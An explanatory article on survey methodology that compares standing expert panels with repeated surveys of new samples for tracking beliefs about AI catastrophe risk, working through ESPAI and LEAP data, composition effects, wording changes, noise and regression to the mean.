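# Standing expert panels and repeated surveys of new samples as ways to track beliefs about AI risk

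## What is the difference between a standing panel and a repeated survey?

Surveys about AI risk ask people how likely they think it is that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, including human extinction. Researchers have asked people who build AI systems, economists, policy staff, skilled forecasters and the general public. A single survey measures opinion on one date. To find out whether opinion is changing, researchers can survey the same people again, who then form a panel, or draw a new sample each time, which makes the series a repeated cross-section.

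When results change over time, the two designs support rather different conclusions, even though their results look much the same on a chart and news reports tend to describe them in the same words.

### A belief as a number

Worry about AI is too vague to track, so survey designers name an outcome, usually set a date, and ask for a probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from the autumn of 2023 that asked 655 AI researchers how likely it was that, within 100 years, advances in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a way that was about as severe and lasting. Other questions fix the probability and ask for the year by which the respondent thinks an event is that likely to have happened.

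The median and the mean are two ways to summarize hundreds of such answers. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. On the 100-year question, the median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. They differed because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean but not the median.

The mean and median can also change differently over time. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" effect, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%, while the median did not change. It would have been defensible to report either that researchers were less worried or that their level of worry had not changed.

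### Who gets asked

Each round of questioning is called a wave. Before a wave can start, researchers have to decide whom to invite, which is hard with AI experts because no register of them exists. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* distinguishes the target population, everyone the researchers want to learn about, from the frame, the list or other device for reaching them. In this field the frame is nearly always a list of names, and anyone missing from it can't be surveyed.

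For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues listed about 21,800 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of those addresses failed. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 responded, a response rate of 15%.

The other 85% may think differently from the people who replied. *Response Rates Calculator*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), warns against reading too much into the response rate, because some of the least biased results have come from surveys with rather low ones. Results are biased when the people who reply hold different opinions from those who do not, and a low rate leaves room for that without proving it. For tracking change, a steady bias matters less than a shifting one. If anxious researchers are over-represented to the same degree in both waves,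 the difference between the waves should still be roughly right.

### The same people or new people

Both designs repeat the same questions over time, but a repeated cross-section uses a new sample each time, while a panel surveys the same units (people, households or firms) again (Lipps, 2021, *Panel Surveys*).

The 2023 survey belongs to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the main example in this field of a repeated survey of new samples. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting recent authors each time. The main example of a panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned the same group roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. Its members include 339 experts,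 a set of superforecasters (people who were very accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments) and members of the US public.

Neither ESPAI nor LEAP fits its category exactly. A researcher who publishes every year may get an ESPAI invitation every time, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says that some people presumably remember taking it before. The series is still a repeated cross-section as long as nobody links a person's answers across years. LEAP's monthly surveys mostly contain new questions, and the panel did not answer any question a second time until the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Later analysis depends on having matched respondents, people whose answers to the same question at two dates can be linked.

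Linking matters because net change can differ from gross change. Net change is the movement of the group's average or median between two waves. Gross change is the total movement of individuals, upward and downward, whether or not it cancels out. Datta, O’Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, explain that a panel can estimate both, but a repeated cross-section can estimate only net change. Lipps uses the textbook example of unemployment, where the rate can look stable from year to year even though far more people enter and leave unemployment than that stability suggests.

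Surveying people once and asking whether they have become more worried is a poor way to measure changes in opinion. Lipps notes that people recall facts such as past jobs fairly well, but that questions about how they used to feel are prone to recall error. Datta and colleagues ask the reader to imagine having to report what they thought of the president's performance on a particular day months ago. A researcher trying to remember what probability of extinction they would have given in 2023 is in no better position, and may well reconstruct the old figure from the present one.

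Panels have two problems that repeated surveys of new samples avoid. The first is attrition, which Hillygus and Snell (2017) describe as people completing the first wave but not taking part in later ones. The second is panel conditioning, a change in beliefs or answers caused by having been surveyed before. For example, being asked about AI risk in June might lead someone to read about it in July and change their views.

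### Four reasons a figure can move

Suppose respondents' median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rises from 5% in one wave to 10% in the next. One or more of four different causes could explain the increase.

People may have changed their minds. Nearly every reader assumes this, and there is often a plausible cause. Between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI waves, for instance, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many people signed two public letters warning about AI.

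Results can also change between waves because different people answered, which is called composition change. The 2023 wave of ESPAI surveyed researchers who had published in six venues, where earlier waves had used two. Respondents from the original two venues held very similar opinions to the full sample, so the wider frame probably had little effect on the results. Grace and colleagues also found that respondents who did their undergraduate study in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. If the share of such respondents rose from 30% to 50% between two waves, a simple average of all forecasts would move about two years earlier (0.2 × 11) even if nobody had changed their mind. Even with an unchanged frame, chance affects who responds. One ESPAI question on extinction had only 149 answers in 2022, with a standard deviation of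 22 percentage points, so chance alone would typically put the mean off by nearly two points.

The question may have changed, and small edits can have large effects. In the 2023 wave, some respondents gave the year by which they saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans at everything, while others gave probabilities for fixed years. The answers implied an even chance in 17 years under one format and 34 under the other. Wording also affected the extinction questions. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, and another asked only about cases where humans prove unable to control advanced AI. The second event is narrower, so it cannot be more probable than the first, yet its median was 10% against 5%. No respondent was inconsistent, because different people answered each version, but a survey that switched from the first version to the second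 between waves could have reported that concern had doubled. Keeping the wording fixed does not entirely solve the problem, because a question about what will happen "by 2040" covers fifteen years when asked in 2025 and fourteen a year later.

Finally, the answers may be noisy. Hardly anyone has a settled probability of human extinction, so people who are asked for one give a round number that seems roughly right. Someone who says 5% on Monday might say 10% on Friday without having learned anything new. Because so many answers fall on the same few round numbers, the median can jump from one to the next when just a few people near the middle change their answers.

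An invented example shows how these accounts can produce the same result. Five experts answer a survey on the chance of an AI catastrophe within 100 years. A year later a second survey gets five answers. The table gives four versions of what happened in between, with all figures in per cent.

| Expert | First survey | Second: minds changed | Second: different people | Second: question changed | Second: noisy answers |
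|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | no answer | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Cleo | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Dev | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Eva | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Finn | not asked | not asked | 10 | not asked | not asked |
| **Median** | **5** | **10** | **10** | **10** | **10** |
| **Mean** | **7.6** | **9.4** | **9.4** | **9.4** | **9.4** |

In the "minds changed" column, Ana, Ben and Cleo have each become more worried. In the next column, nobody has become more worried. Ana did not reply, and her replacement, Finn, would also have said 10% the year before. Under "question changed", the organisers dropped the words "within the next 100 years". Three of the experts gave higher figures because they were now counting later centuries too, but their view of the next hundred years had not changed. In the last column, everyone whose answer changed was choosing between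 neighbouring round numbers, and Eva happened to pick a lower one than before.

The median doubles every time, and the mean always rises by the same amount. The five answers to the second survey are always 2, 5, 10, 10 and 20, so publishing the full set of answers without names would not help.

Linking the answers to names helps with some of this. An analyst who could follow each person would see that Ana had gone, that Finn had arrived, and that the four who answered both times had not changed their answers. Noise is harder to detect. Some people go up while others come down, and much of the movement should reverse if the organisers ask a third time, but two waves alone cannot show whether Cleo reconsidered or merely wavered. A panel gives no protection against a changed question, because the columns for changed minds and for a changed question are identical for every person. Organisers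 can guard against this by keeping the wording fixed, or by giving the old and new wordings to random halves of the same wave and measuring the gap. ESPAI does both. Its questions have stayed almost the same since 2016, and its organisers randomly assign several versions where wording seems likely to matter.

### "Experts now more worried about AI"

The rise in a headline like this suggests that experts have learned something new about AI only if individual experts changed their minds. If they did, they presumably had a reason, and because they know the subject best, it is worth finding out what it was. If the survey simply reached a more anxious set of experts, the rise is no evidence that anyone has learned anything new.

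*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, uses the same shorthand. It reports a 13-year shift in expert forecasts of when machines will outperform humans at every task, based on ESPAI's aggregate date moving from 2060 in the 2022 wave to 2047 in the 2023 wave. It also notes that framing alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years. The group's forecast probably did shift, since the wording hardly changed and researchers from the two original venues gave similar answers to everyone else. But a difference between two samples cannot show whether most researchers brought their forecasts forward somewhat or a minority brought theirs forward by decades.

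News reports often rely on less evidence than that. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The article said unease about the pace was "no longer" confined to a small group of safety campaigners. The survey measured opinion on one date, so showing that unease had spread would require an earlier measurement for comparison.

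In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, 34.7% of those asked preferred slower AI progress, but comparing that with the later figure of more than half doesn't establish that more researchers have become cautious. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, on a scale from "much slower" to "much faster" that had no option for stopping. Showing that researchers changed their minds would require the same question at both dates, and either the same researchers or good evidence that the two samples were alike.

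## What can surveys of new samples show about changing beliefs?

ESPAI's questions have hardly changed, so what its trends can show depends mainly on whether the respondents in one wave resemble those in the last. This is hard to judge because much of the machine learning field's membership turns over within a few years.

### Three published waves and one still missing

The 2016 and 2022 waves drew on authors who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2022 wave invited a random half of those authors because another team was surveying the rest. In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal. The 2016 counts of invitations and responses come from the paper on that wave, published in 2018. "High-level machine intelligence" is ESPAI's name for machines that outperform humans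 at every task.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 (half of authors) | 6 |
| Authors contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
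| Extinction or similar from AI advances, median | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar from loss of control, median | not asked | 10% | 10% |

The dates come from an average forecast, which may not match any single respondent's. Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. AI Impacts first published the date from the 2022 survey as 2059, and it became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning.

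The longest series on catastrophe comes from asking people to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the "extremely bad" outcome has never changed, although the mean rose by five points and then fell by five. The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence also barely changed between 2016 and 2022, but because six years had passed, the expected wait fell from 45 years to about 37.

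The results of the 2024 wave do not appear to have come out yet, though AI Impacts described them as "coming soon" in October 2025. The newest published figures therefore date from October 2023, which is a long time ago in this field.

### What a new sample does well

A new sample describes the field as it is at the time of the survey, including newcomers, who can make up much of it. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) followed computer science preprint authors from 2021 to 2025. The number of active authors nearly doubled. More than half of the 2021 authors posted nothing in 2025, and about two-thirds of the 2025 authors were new to the preprint server. So for every 100 authors in 2021 there were nearly 200 in 2025, of whom fewer than 50 came from the original 100. A panel recruited in 2021, with no later additions, would have missed roughly three-quarters of the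 authors active in 2025.

Those figures cover all of computer science, and Li and colleagues found that most of the newcomers had already published elsewhere, so the figures somewhat overstate how new they were. But a sampling frame built from publications at particular venues works the same way, since people enter it when they publish there and leave it when they stop.

Large samples are also affordable, because each person takes part only once. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that offered payment to 1,003 people and none to another 1,003. The group offered payment responded more, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Payments totalled roughly $100,000, and 2,778 researchers responded.

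Size determines how small a change the series can detect. When two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference between their means is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the answers in a wave and n is the number of them. On the general extinction question the mean went from 15.7% in 2022 (149 answers, standard deviation 22.1) to 16.2% in 2023 (1,321 answers, standard deviation 23). The standard error is about 1.9 points, so the data fit anything from a fall of three points to a rise of four. With 1,321 answers in both waves, the margin would have been less than half as wide. The two results look almost identical, but a real shift of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

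New samples also largely avoid panel conditioning. ESPAI only partly avoids it, because the survey reaches some authors more than once. In 2022, AI Impacts also deliberately recontacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey, for a separate comparison of matched respondents. Adding four venues in 2023 diluted any effect of this repeated contact.

### Who changed, the researchers or the list?

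Turnover in this field was already high before the current boom. *Analysis of Computer Science Communities Based on DBLP* (2010), which used a bibliography of computer science papers, reported that on average 60% of ICML's authors were newcomers and 52% were leavers. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) counted 1.38 million people who published in computer science between 2016 and 2020, a period that covers most of the gap between ESPAI's first two waves. About 59% of them had no earlier publication in the database. Half of ESPAI's 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so the 2016 list could have included few of that half.

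Suppose some people belong to the field at both dates (stayers), others leave after the first wave and others join before the second. The change in the average is then

[p₂S₂ + (1 − p₂)N] − [p₁S₁ + (1 − p₁)L]

S₁ and S₂ are the stayers' averages in the two waves, L is the leavers' average, N is the newcomers' average, and p₁ and p₂ are the stayers' shares of the two waves. ESPAI gives the total for each bracket but not the averages inside it.

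Suppose the average risk estimate in the first wave is 10%, both overall and among the people who also answer the second wave. These repeat respondents make up a quarter of the second wave. If their average doubles to 20% while newcomers average 6.7%, the overall average is still 10% (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 6.7). The series would not show that the repeat respondents had become more worried.

Newcomers may well think differently from the people they replace. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) traced the careers of more than 5,000 machine learning researchers. After 2012 the leading venues turned towards deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, and previously successful researchers adapted more slowly. A list of NeurIPS authors changes with the kind of work NeurIPS accepts, and researchers who entered the field through deep learning may plausibly expect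 more from it than those it displaced.

In ESPAI's largest change in attitude, the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. With 167 and 263 answers, a 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Newcomers could account for the whole increase. If they made up three-fifths of the 2022 respondents and the rest still stood at 49%, about 82% of the newcomers would have had to hold this view, which is high but possible. It seems more likely that some people changed their minds and some were replaced by people with different views, but the published results don't show how much each contributed.

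The 13-year shift in the date for high-level machine intelligence between 2022 and 2023 is better supported. Only 14 months separated the two waves. Among respondents who had to name a year, a test that trims the most extreme answers put the shift at 12.5 years, with an interval from 7.6 to 17.4. Adding publication venues made little difference, because respondents from the new venues gave a date that differed by only about three months from the date given by those from the original venues. Grace and colleagues also found no significant effect of citations or time in the field, though each of those comparisons included only about 200 people. Even replacing a sample in which nobody had studied in Asia with one in which everybody had would move the date by only about 11 years. Most of the shift was probably a real change in beliefs, although the samples could have differed in ways that were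 not measured.

Worry about extinction differs slightly by seniority. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 51% of those with ten or more years in their field and 48% of those with twenty or more. An influx of junior researchers would therefore raise this measure slightly. The effect is too weak to produce a large swing, but ESPAI's results on extinction have changed little, so a small increase due to newcomers could be hiding a small decline among everyone else.

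Changes in question wording can also create an apparent trend, even when the population stays the same. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors, whose median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Adding that result to the ESPAI series gives 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%, which looks as if concern fell over three years and then rose again. But the 2019 team had reworded many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so AI Impacts does not treat its results as directly comparable.

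### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is one of several critical responses to the 2023 wave. A common suspicion is that researchers who worry about AI were more willing to take part, which would inflate the results. Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, answered her critics in an FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025.

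Grace mainly argues that most people had little chance to decide whether to take part based on their opinions about risk. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In the worst case Grace considers, the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people, and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the later extinction question. The true medians would then be the answers now at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, which are both still 5%.

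She concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or something similar was again 5%.

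Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who had not responded. Women, people in industry and highly cited authors were under-represented, as were researchers in Asia, who responded at 84% of the average rate. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median probability of extinction of 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe, so the under-representation of researchers in Asia makes the results look less alarming than they should.

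These replies are a good answer to the charge that a committed minority produced the 5%, but a weaker one to the possibility that people who find the whole subject silly stayed away. Leaving out the most engaged respondents does not show how people who refused would have answered. There is very little direct evidence about refusers. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, only 12 replied, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research. Weighting can correct for some differences between respondents and non-respondents, but only in measured traits. Grace herself lists non-response among the survey's real limitations and suggests paying some people far more than $50 to see whether the answers change.

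Her defence is also mostly about 2023, but measuring a trend requires the bias to be similar in both waves. In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished the survey. The question on long-run outcomes went to everyone, but 559 of 738 people answered it in 2022 (76%), compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023 (97%). The mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between those waves. If the 179 people missing in 2022 were mostly unworried, some of the fall came from people like them finishing in 2023. Even if all 179 had said 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above 9%. Uneven completion could therefore explain up to about two-thirds of the apparent growth in optimism, but not all of it.

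### A different set of experts

Asking a different kind of expert changes the results much more than any of these effects. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed the people due to attend. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median probability of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

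The ESPAI question closest to the summit's has a 100-year limit, and answers to it in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The summit's question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, while ESPAI's covered only AI and required the disempowerment to be as severe as extinction. Both differences should raise the summit's figure. One attendee, for example, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. The summit's earlier deadline should lower its figure, since 2100 was 74 years away. The summit survey also came 28 months later, after a great deal of progress in AI.

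These differences seem unlikely to produce a fivefold gap by themselves. The main reason for the gap is probably that people tend to become leaders in AI safety because they already think the danger is large. There is a milder version of this pattern within ESPAI, where respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%. At the low end, Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%.

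Even a modest change in the mix of respondents could therefore outweigh the changes ESPAI has measured. If a tenth of a sample were replaced by people with the summit attendees' views, the mean would rise by about two points (0.1 × 19.7), four times the half-point rise on the general extinction question between 2022 and 2023. Similarly, a chart of the 2023 and 2026 medians would show a rise from 5% to 25% in little more than two years, but most of that rise is probably due to the change in who was asked.

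## What does following the same people reveal that a shifting median hides?

Following the same respondents lets an analyst count how many people changed their answers and separate those changes from the effect of people joining and leaving, which ESPAI's medians don't allow. The main difficulty is that people who answer imprecisely seem to keep changing their minds, even when their beliefs stay the same.

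### Ten forecasters, one median

Suppose ten forecasters estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and do so again a year later. Their first answers, in per cent, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 20. The second set contains the same ten numbers, so the median (5%), the mean (6.1%) and a chart of the answers are all unchanged. But eight of the ten people have changed their answers. The table counts people by their first answer (rows) and second answer (columns).

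| First answer | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **2** | **3** | **2** | **1** | **10** |

The encyclopedia entry *Panel Studies* calls this a turnover table and treats it as the starting point of panel analysis. The two people on the diagonal gave the same answer twice. The five to the right of it raised their answers, and the three to the left lowered theirs. The rises total 31 points and so do the falls, so the net change is zero, while the gross change is 62 points, or an average of 6.2 per person.

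A repeated cross-section gives only the totals in the last row and the last column. Many different tables fit those totals, including one in which nobody changed their answer. In this example, the gross change could be anything from 0 to 78 points. ESPAI's median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in three waves, which is equally consistent with individual views staying the same and with people repeatedly changing their views in ways that offset each other.

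Forecasters in other fields do revise their forecasts in different directions at the same time. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) studied 22 series of quarterly forecasts of the US economy, including inflation, output and interest rates. The forecasts covered decades and came from two panels of about 40 professionals each. For every series, in most quarters, fewer than 80% of the forecasters revised in the same direction.

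The median can move in the opposite direction from most people's estimates. If three people first say 1%, 5% and 10%, and later say 4%, 2% and 12%, in the same order, two of the three have gone up, but the median has fallen from 5% to 4%. Means are easier to work with, because the average of the individual changes equals the change in the average, provided the same people answer both times.

### Separating changed minds from changed membership

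A little algebra on the earlier formula for the change in the mean separates the effect of people leaving and joining from that of the people who stayed. With S, L and N again standing for the averages of stayers, leavers and newcomers, and p for the stayers' share of a wave, the two overall averages are

first wave: p₁S₁ + (1 − p₁)L = S₁ + (1 − p₁)(L − S₁)

second wave: p₂S₂ + (1 − p₂)N = S₂ + (1 − p₂)(N − S₂)

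Subtracting the first from the second gives

change in mean = (S₂ − S₁) + (1 − p₂)(N − S₂) − (1 − p₁)(L − S₁)

So the overall change equals the stayers' own change, plus the newcomers' share of the second wave times their difference from the stayers in that wave, minus the leavers' share of the first wave times their difference from the stayers in that wave.

Suppose 70 people with an average estimate of 12% stay in a panel, and 30 people with an average of 6% leave after the first wave. The first average is 10.2% (0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 6). If nobody joins and nobody changes their mind, the second average is 12%. In the formula, the whole rise of 1.8 points comes from the leavers (−0.3 × (6 − 12) = 1.8). If the stayers had become slightly less worried and their average had dropped to 11%, the published average would still have risen from 10.2% to 11%.

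Newcomers can also hide a change. In the earlier example, the repeated survey's average stayed at 10% because the stayers' doubled estimates raised it by 10 points and the newcomers' lower estimates reduced it by about 10 (0.75 × (6.7 − 20)).

Economists use the same formula to find out whether a country's firms have become more productive or whether the unproductive ones have merely closed. Melitz and Polanec (2015) derived it for that purpose in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, and explained why each group should be compared with the stayers in its own period. Older methods used one benchmark for every group, such as the first-period average. Suppose every expert's estimate rises from 10% to 15%, and newcomers, who make up 40% of the second wave, also say 15%. Measuring the newcomers against the old average of 10% would attribute two of the five points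 to their arrival (0.4 × 5), even though the average would have been 15% without them. Melitz and Polanec found that this kind of error accounted for up to ten percentage points of productivity growth in Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000.

The formula works only for means, because the medians of two groups do not determine the median of the combined group. It also does not measure what people who left the panel now think. If their views moved in a different direction from those of the people who stayed, researchers can bound the error only by making assumptions about the missing answers.

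### A small panel can do the work of a large survey

Experts' estimates of AI risk differ enormously, so a new sample may by chance include a few more alarmed people than the last one. When the same people answer twice, subtracting each person's first estimate from their second removes the effect of how high or low their estimates usually are.

How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's two answers. It is close to 1 when people who gave high answers the first time also give high answers the second time, and 0 when the first answer is no guide to the second. If the answers in both waves have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of one person's change is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ). For n people, the standard error of the average change is therefore

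same people: σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

separate samples: σ√(2/n)

To measure change as precisely as a panel does, surveys of new samples need 1/(1 − ρ) times as many people in each wave, where ρ is the correlation between the same person's answers in two waves. If ρ is 0.8, they need five times as many.

The next table applies the formulas to a panel of 339 people, the number of experts in LEAP. It uses a standard deviation of 23 points, the figure from ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023.

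| Correlation between a person's two answers | Standard error of the change, panel of 339 (points) | People per wave that separate samples would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 339 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 678 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 1,695 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 3,390 |

ESPAI had 1,321 answers to that question in 2023. Two separate samples of that size would measure the change between surveys with a standard error of 0.90 points. The panel of 339 would do slightly better if the correlation between its members' earlier and later answers were 0.8. In a book chapter on sample size in longitudinal studies, Twisk (2023) also adjusts the standard calculation for the correlation between repeated measurements and for the number of follow-ups.

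The advantage applies only to measuring change. Asking the same people twice gives a less precise estimate of the average level of concern over both waves combined, because the second answer mostly repeats the first. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the error is about a third larger than with new people. An organisation that wants to measure both the level and the change therefore has to work out a sample size for each. Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen (2023), in *A framework for sample size calculations in longitudinal surveys*, consider net and gross change together for surveys that mix old members with new ones.

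In a small panel, a few members who change their estimates sharply can look like a general trend. If one member of a 339-person panel goes from 10% to 90%, the average moves by about a quarter of a percentage point. A small standard error also doesn't show that the panel represents the whole field, because the kind of people in the panel may differ from the rest.

### Why extreme answers seem to moderate

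So far every changed answer has counted as a change in belief, but some changes are noise. If a person's answers are normally distributed around a settled belief with a standard deviation of five points, two of those answers will differ by 5.6 points on average. Almost all of the 6.2 points of gross change per person in the ten-forecaster example could therefore be noise. Net change is less affected by noise because random errors in opposite directions largely cancel.

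Noise also creates a false pattern known as regression to the mean. Suppose 80 out of 100 people have a settled estimate of 10% and the other 20 have a settled estimate of 30%. In each wave, half of each group, chosen at random, report their settled estimate, a quarter report ten points less and a quarter report ten points more. In the first wave, five people say 40% and twenty say 0%. The five all have a settled estimate of 30% and the twenty all have one of 10%, so in the next wave the two sets of people should average 30% and 10%, even though nobody's settled estimate has changed.

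An analyst might conclude that the alarmists and the sceptics were moving towards each other. But in the second wave about five people again say 40%, mostly different ones, and about twenty again say 0%. When noise is the only reason that the correlation falls short of 1, a straight-line prediction of someone's second answer is

mean + ρ × (first answer − mean)

With a mean of 16% and a correlation of 0.8, people who first said 90% would average about 75% on a second asking.

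The spread of the ten forecasters' answers did not change between the first and second surveys, so the group neither converged nor polarised. Sorting people by their first answer makes them appear to converge, because the three who began at 10% or more fell from an average of 13.3% to 4.3%, while the four who began at 1% or 2% rose from 1.5% to 5.5%. But the same ten people appear to polarise if they are sorted by their second answer. The three who ended at 10% or more had risen from an average of 5.7% to 13.3%, and the four who ended at 1% or 2% had fallen from 9% to 1.5%. Any claim that "the most worried experts have calmed down" needs to be checked by sorting on the second answer too, because it relies on people whose first answers were partly high by accident.

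### Telling noise from revision

A third wave can distinguish noisy answers from real changes in belief, given some assumptions. Suppose answers in consecutive waves have a correlation of 0.8. If people's beliefs are fixed and their answers are noisy, the correlation between the first and third waves should also be 0.8. If people answer precisely and their changes in belief last, the changes accumulate, and that correlation should fall to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

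In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used people's first two answers to a question to predict their third, to test whether changes last. If they do, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does, because it is more recent. If beliefs are settled, the first and second should predict it equally well. They applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, whose panels answered three times about two years apart. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the others showed only weak signs.

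A year later, Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, compared full statistical models of the two processes on the same questions. Most questions appeared in three separate panels, which gave 536 datasets. Fixed beliefs with temporary deviations fitted best in 71% of them and lasting revision in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Lasting revision fitted best in all three panels for only three questions. One was whether there is a gun in the home, where changes do tend to last.

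These results are a good reason to doubt that people who change their answers have changed their minds, but they probably understate how much AI experts revise their views. The panels ran between 2006 and 2014 and covered subjects such as civil liberties, gender and religion, on which most adults have had views for decades. Vaisey and Kiley found that lasting changes were rare and seemed to follow major public events, and AI has had several such events in the past few years. Their method can also show only whether some people revised their views, not what share did.

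The other way to measure noise is to repeat the question after a few days, before much has happened, and treat the differences between each person's answers as noise. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 8 points over a few days and 10 points over a year. Variances add, so the standard deviation of real revision over the year is √(10² − 8²), or 6 points. However, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is.

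Asking more often does not solve this. Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, which is a fair reason to want monthly data. But if real revisions accumulate at random to 6 points over a year, they amount to only about 1.7 points in a month (6/√12), while the noise in each comparison is still 8 points. A one-month change in one person's answer is then mostly noise, and detecting real revisions takes many people or many months.

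### How much should a coherent person's estimate move?

Even a real change in someone's beliefs can suggest faulty reasoning. A coherent person follows the rules of probability and updates on evidence accordingly. Their current probability should already reflect what they expect to learn, so it should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If someone at 5% expects to be at 10% on average next year, they should be at 10% now.

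The direction of the next change may still be predictable. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of people in a boat who think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8%. One mile down the river, they will see a sign only if there is no waterfall. They therefore have an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising their estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign and lowering it to zero. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely, and probably but not certainly safe, is in the same position and should expect to become somewhat more worried before becoming less so.

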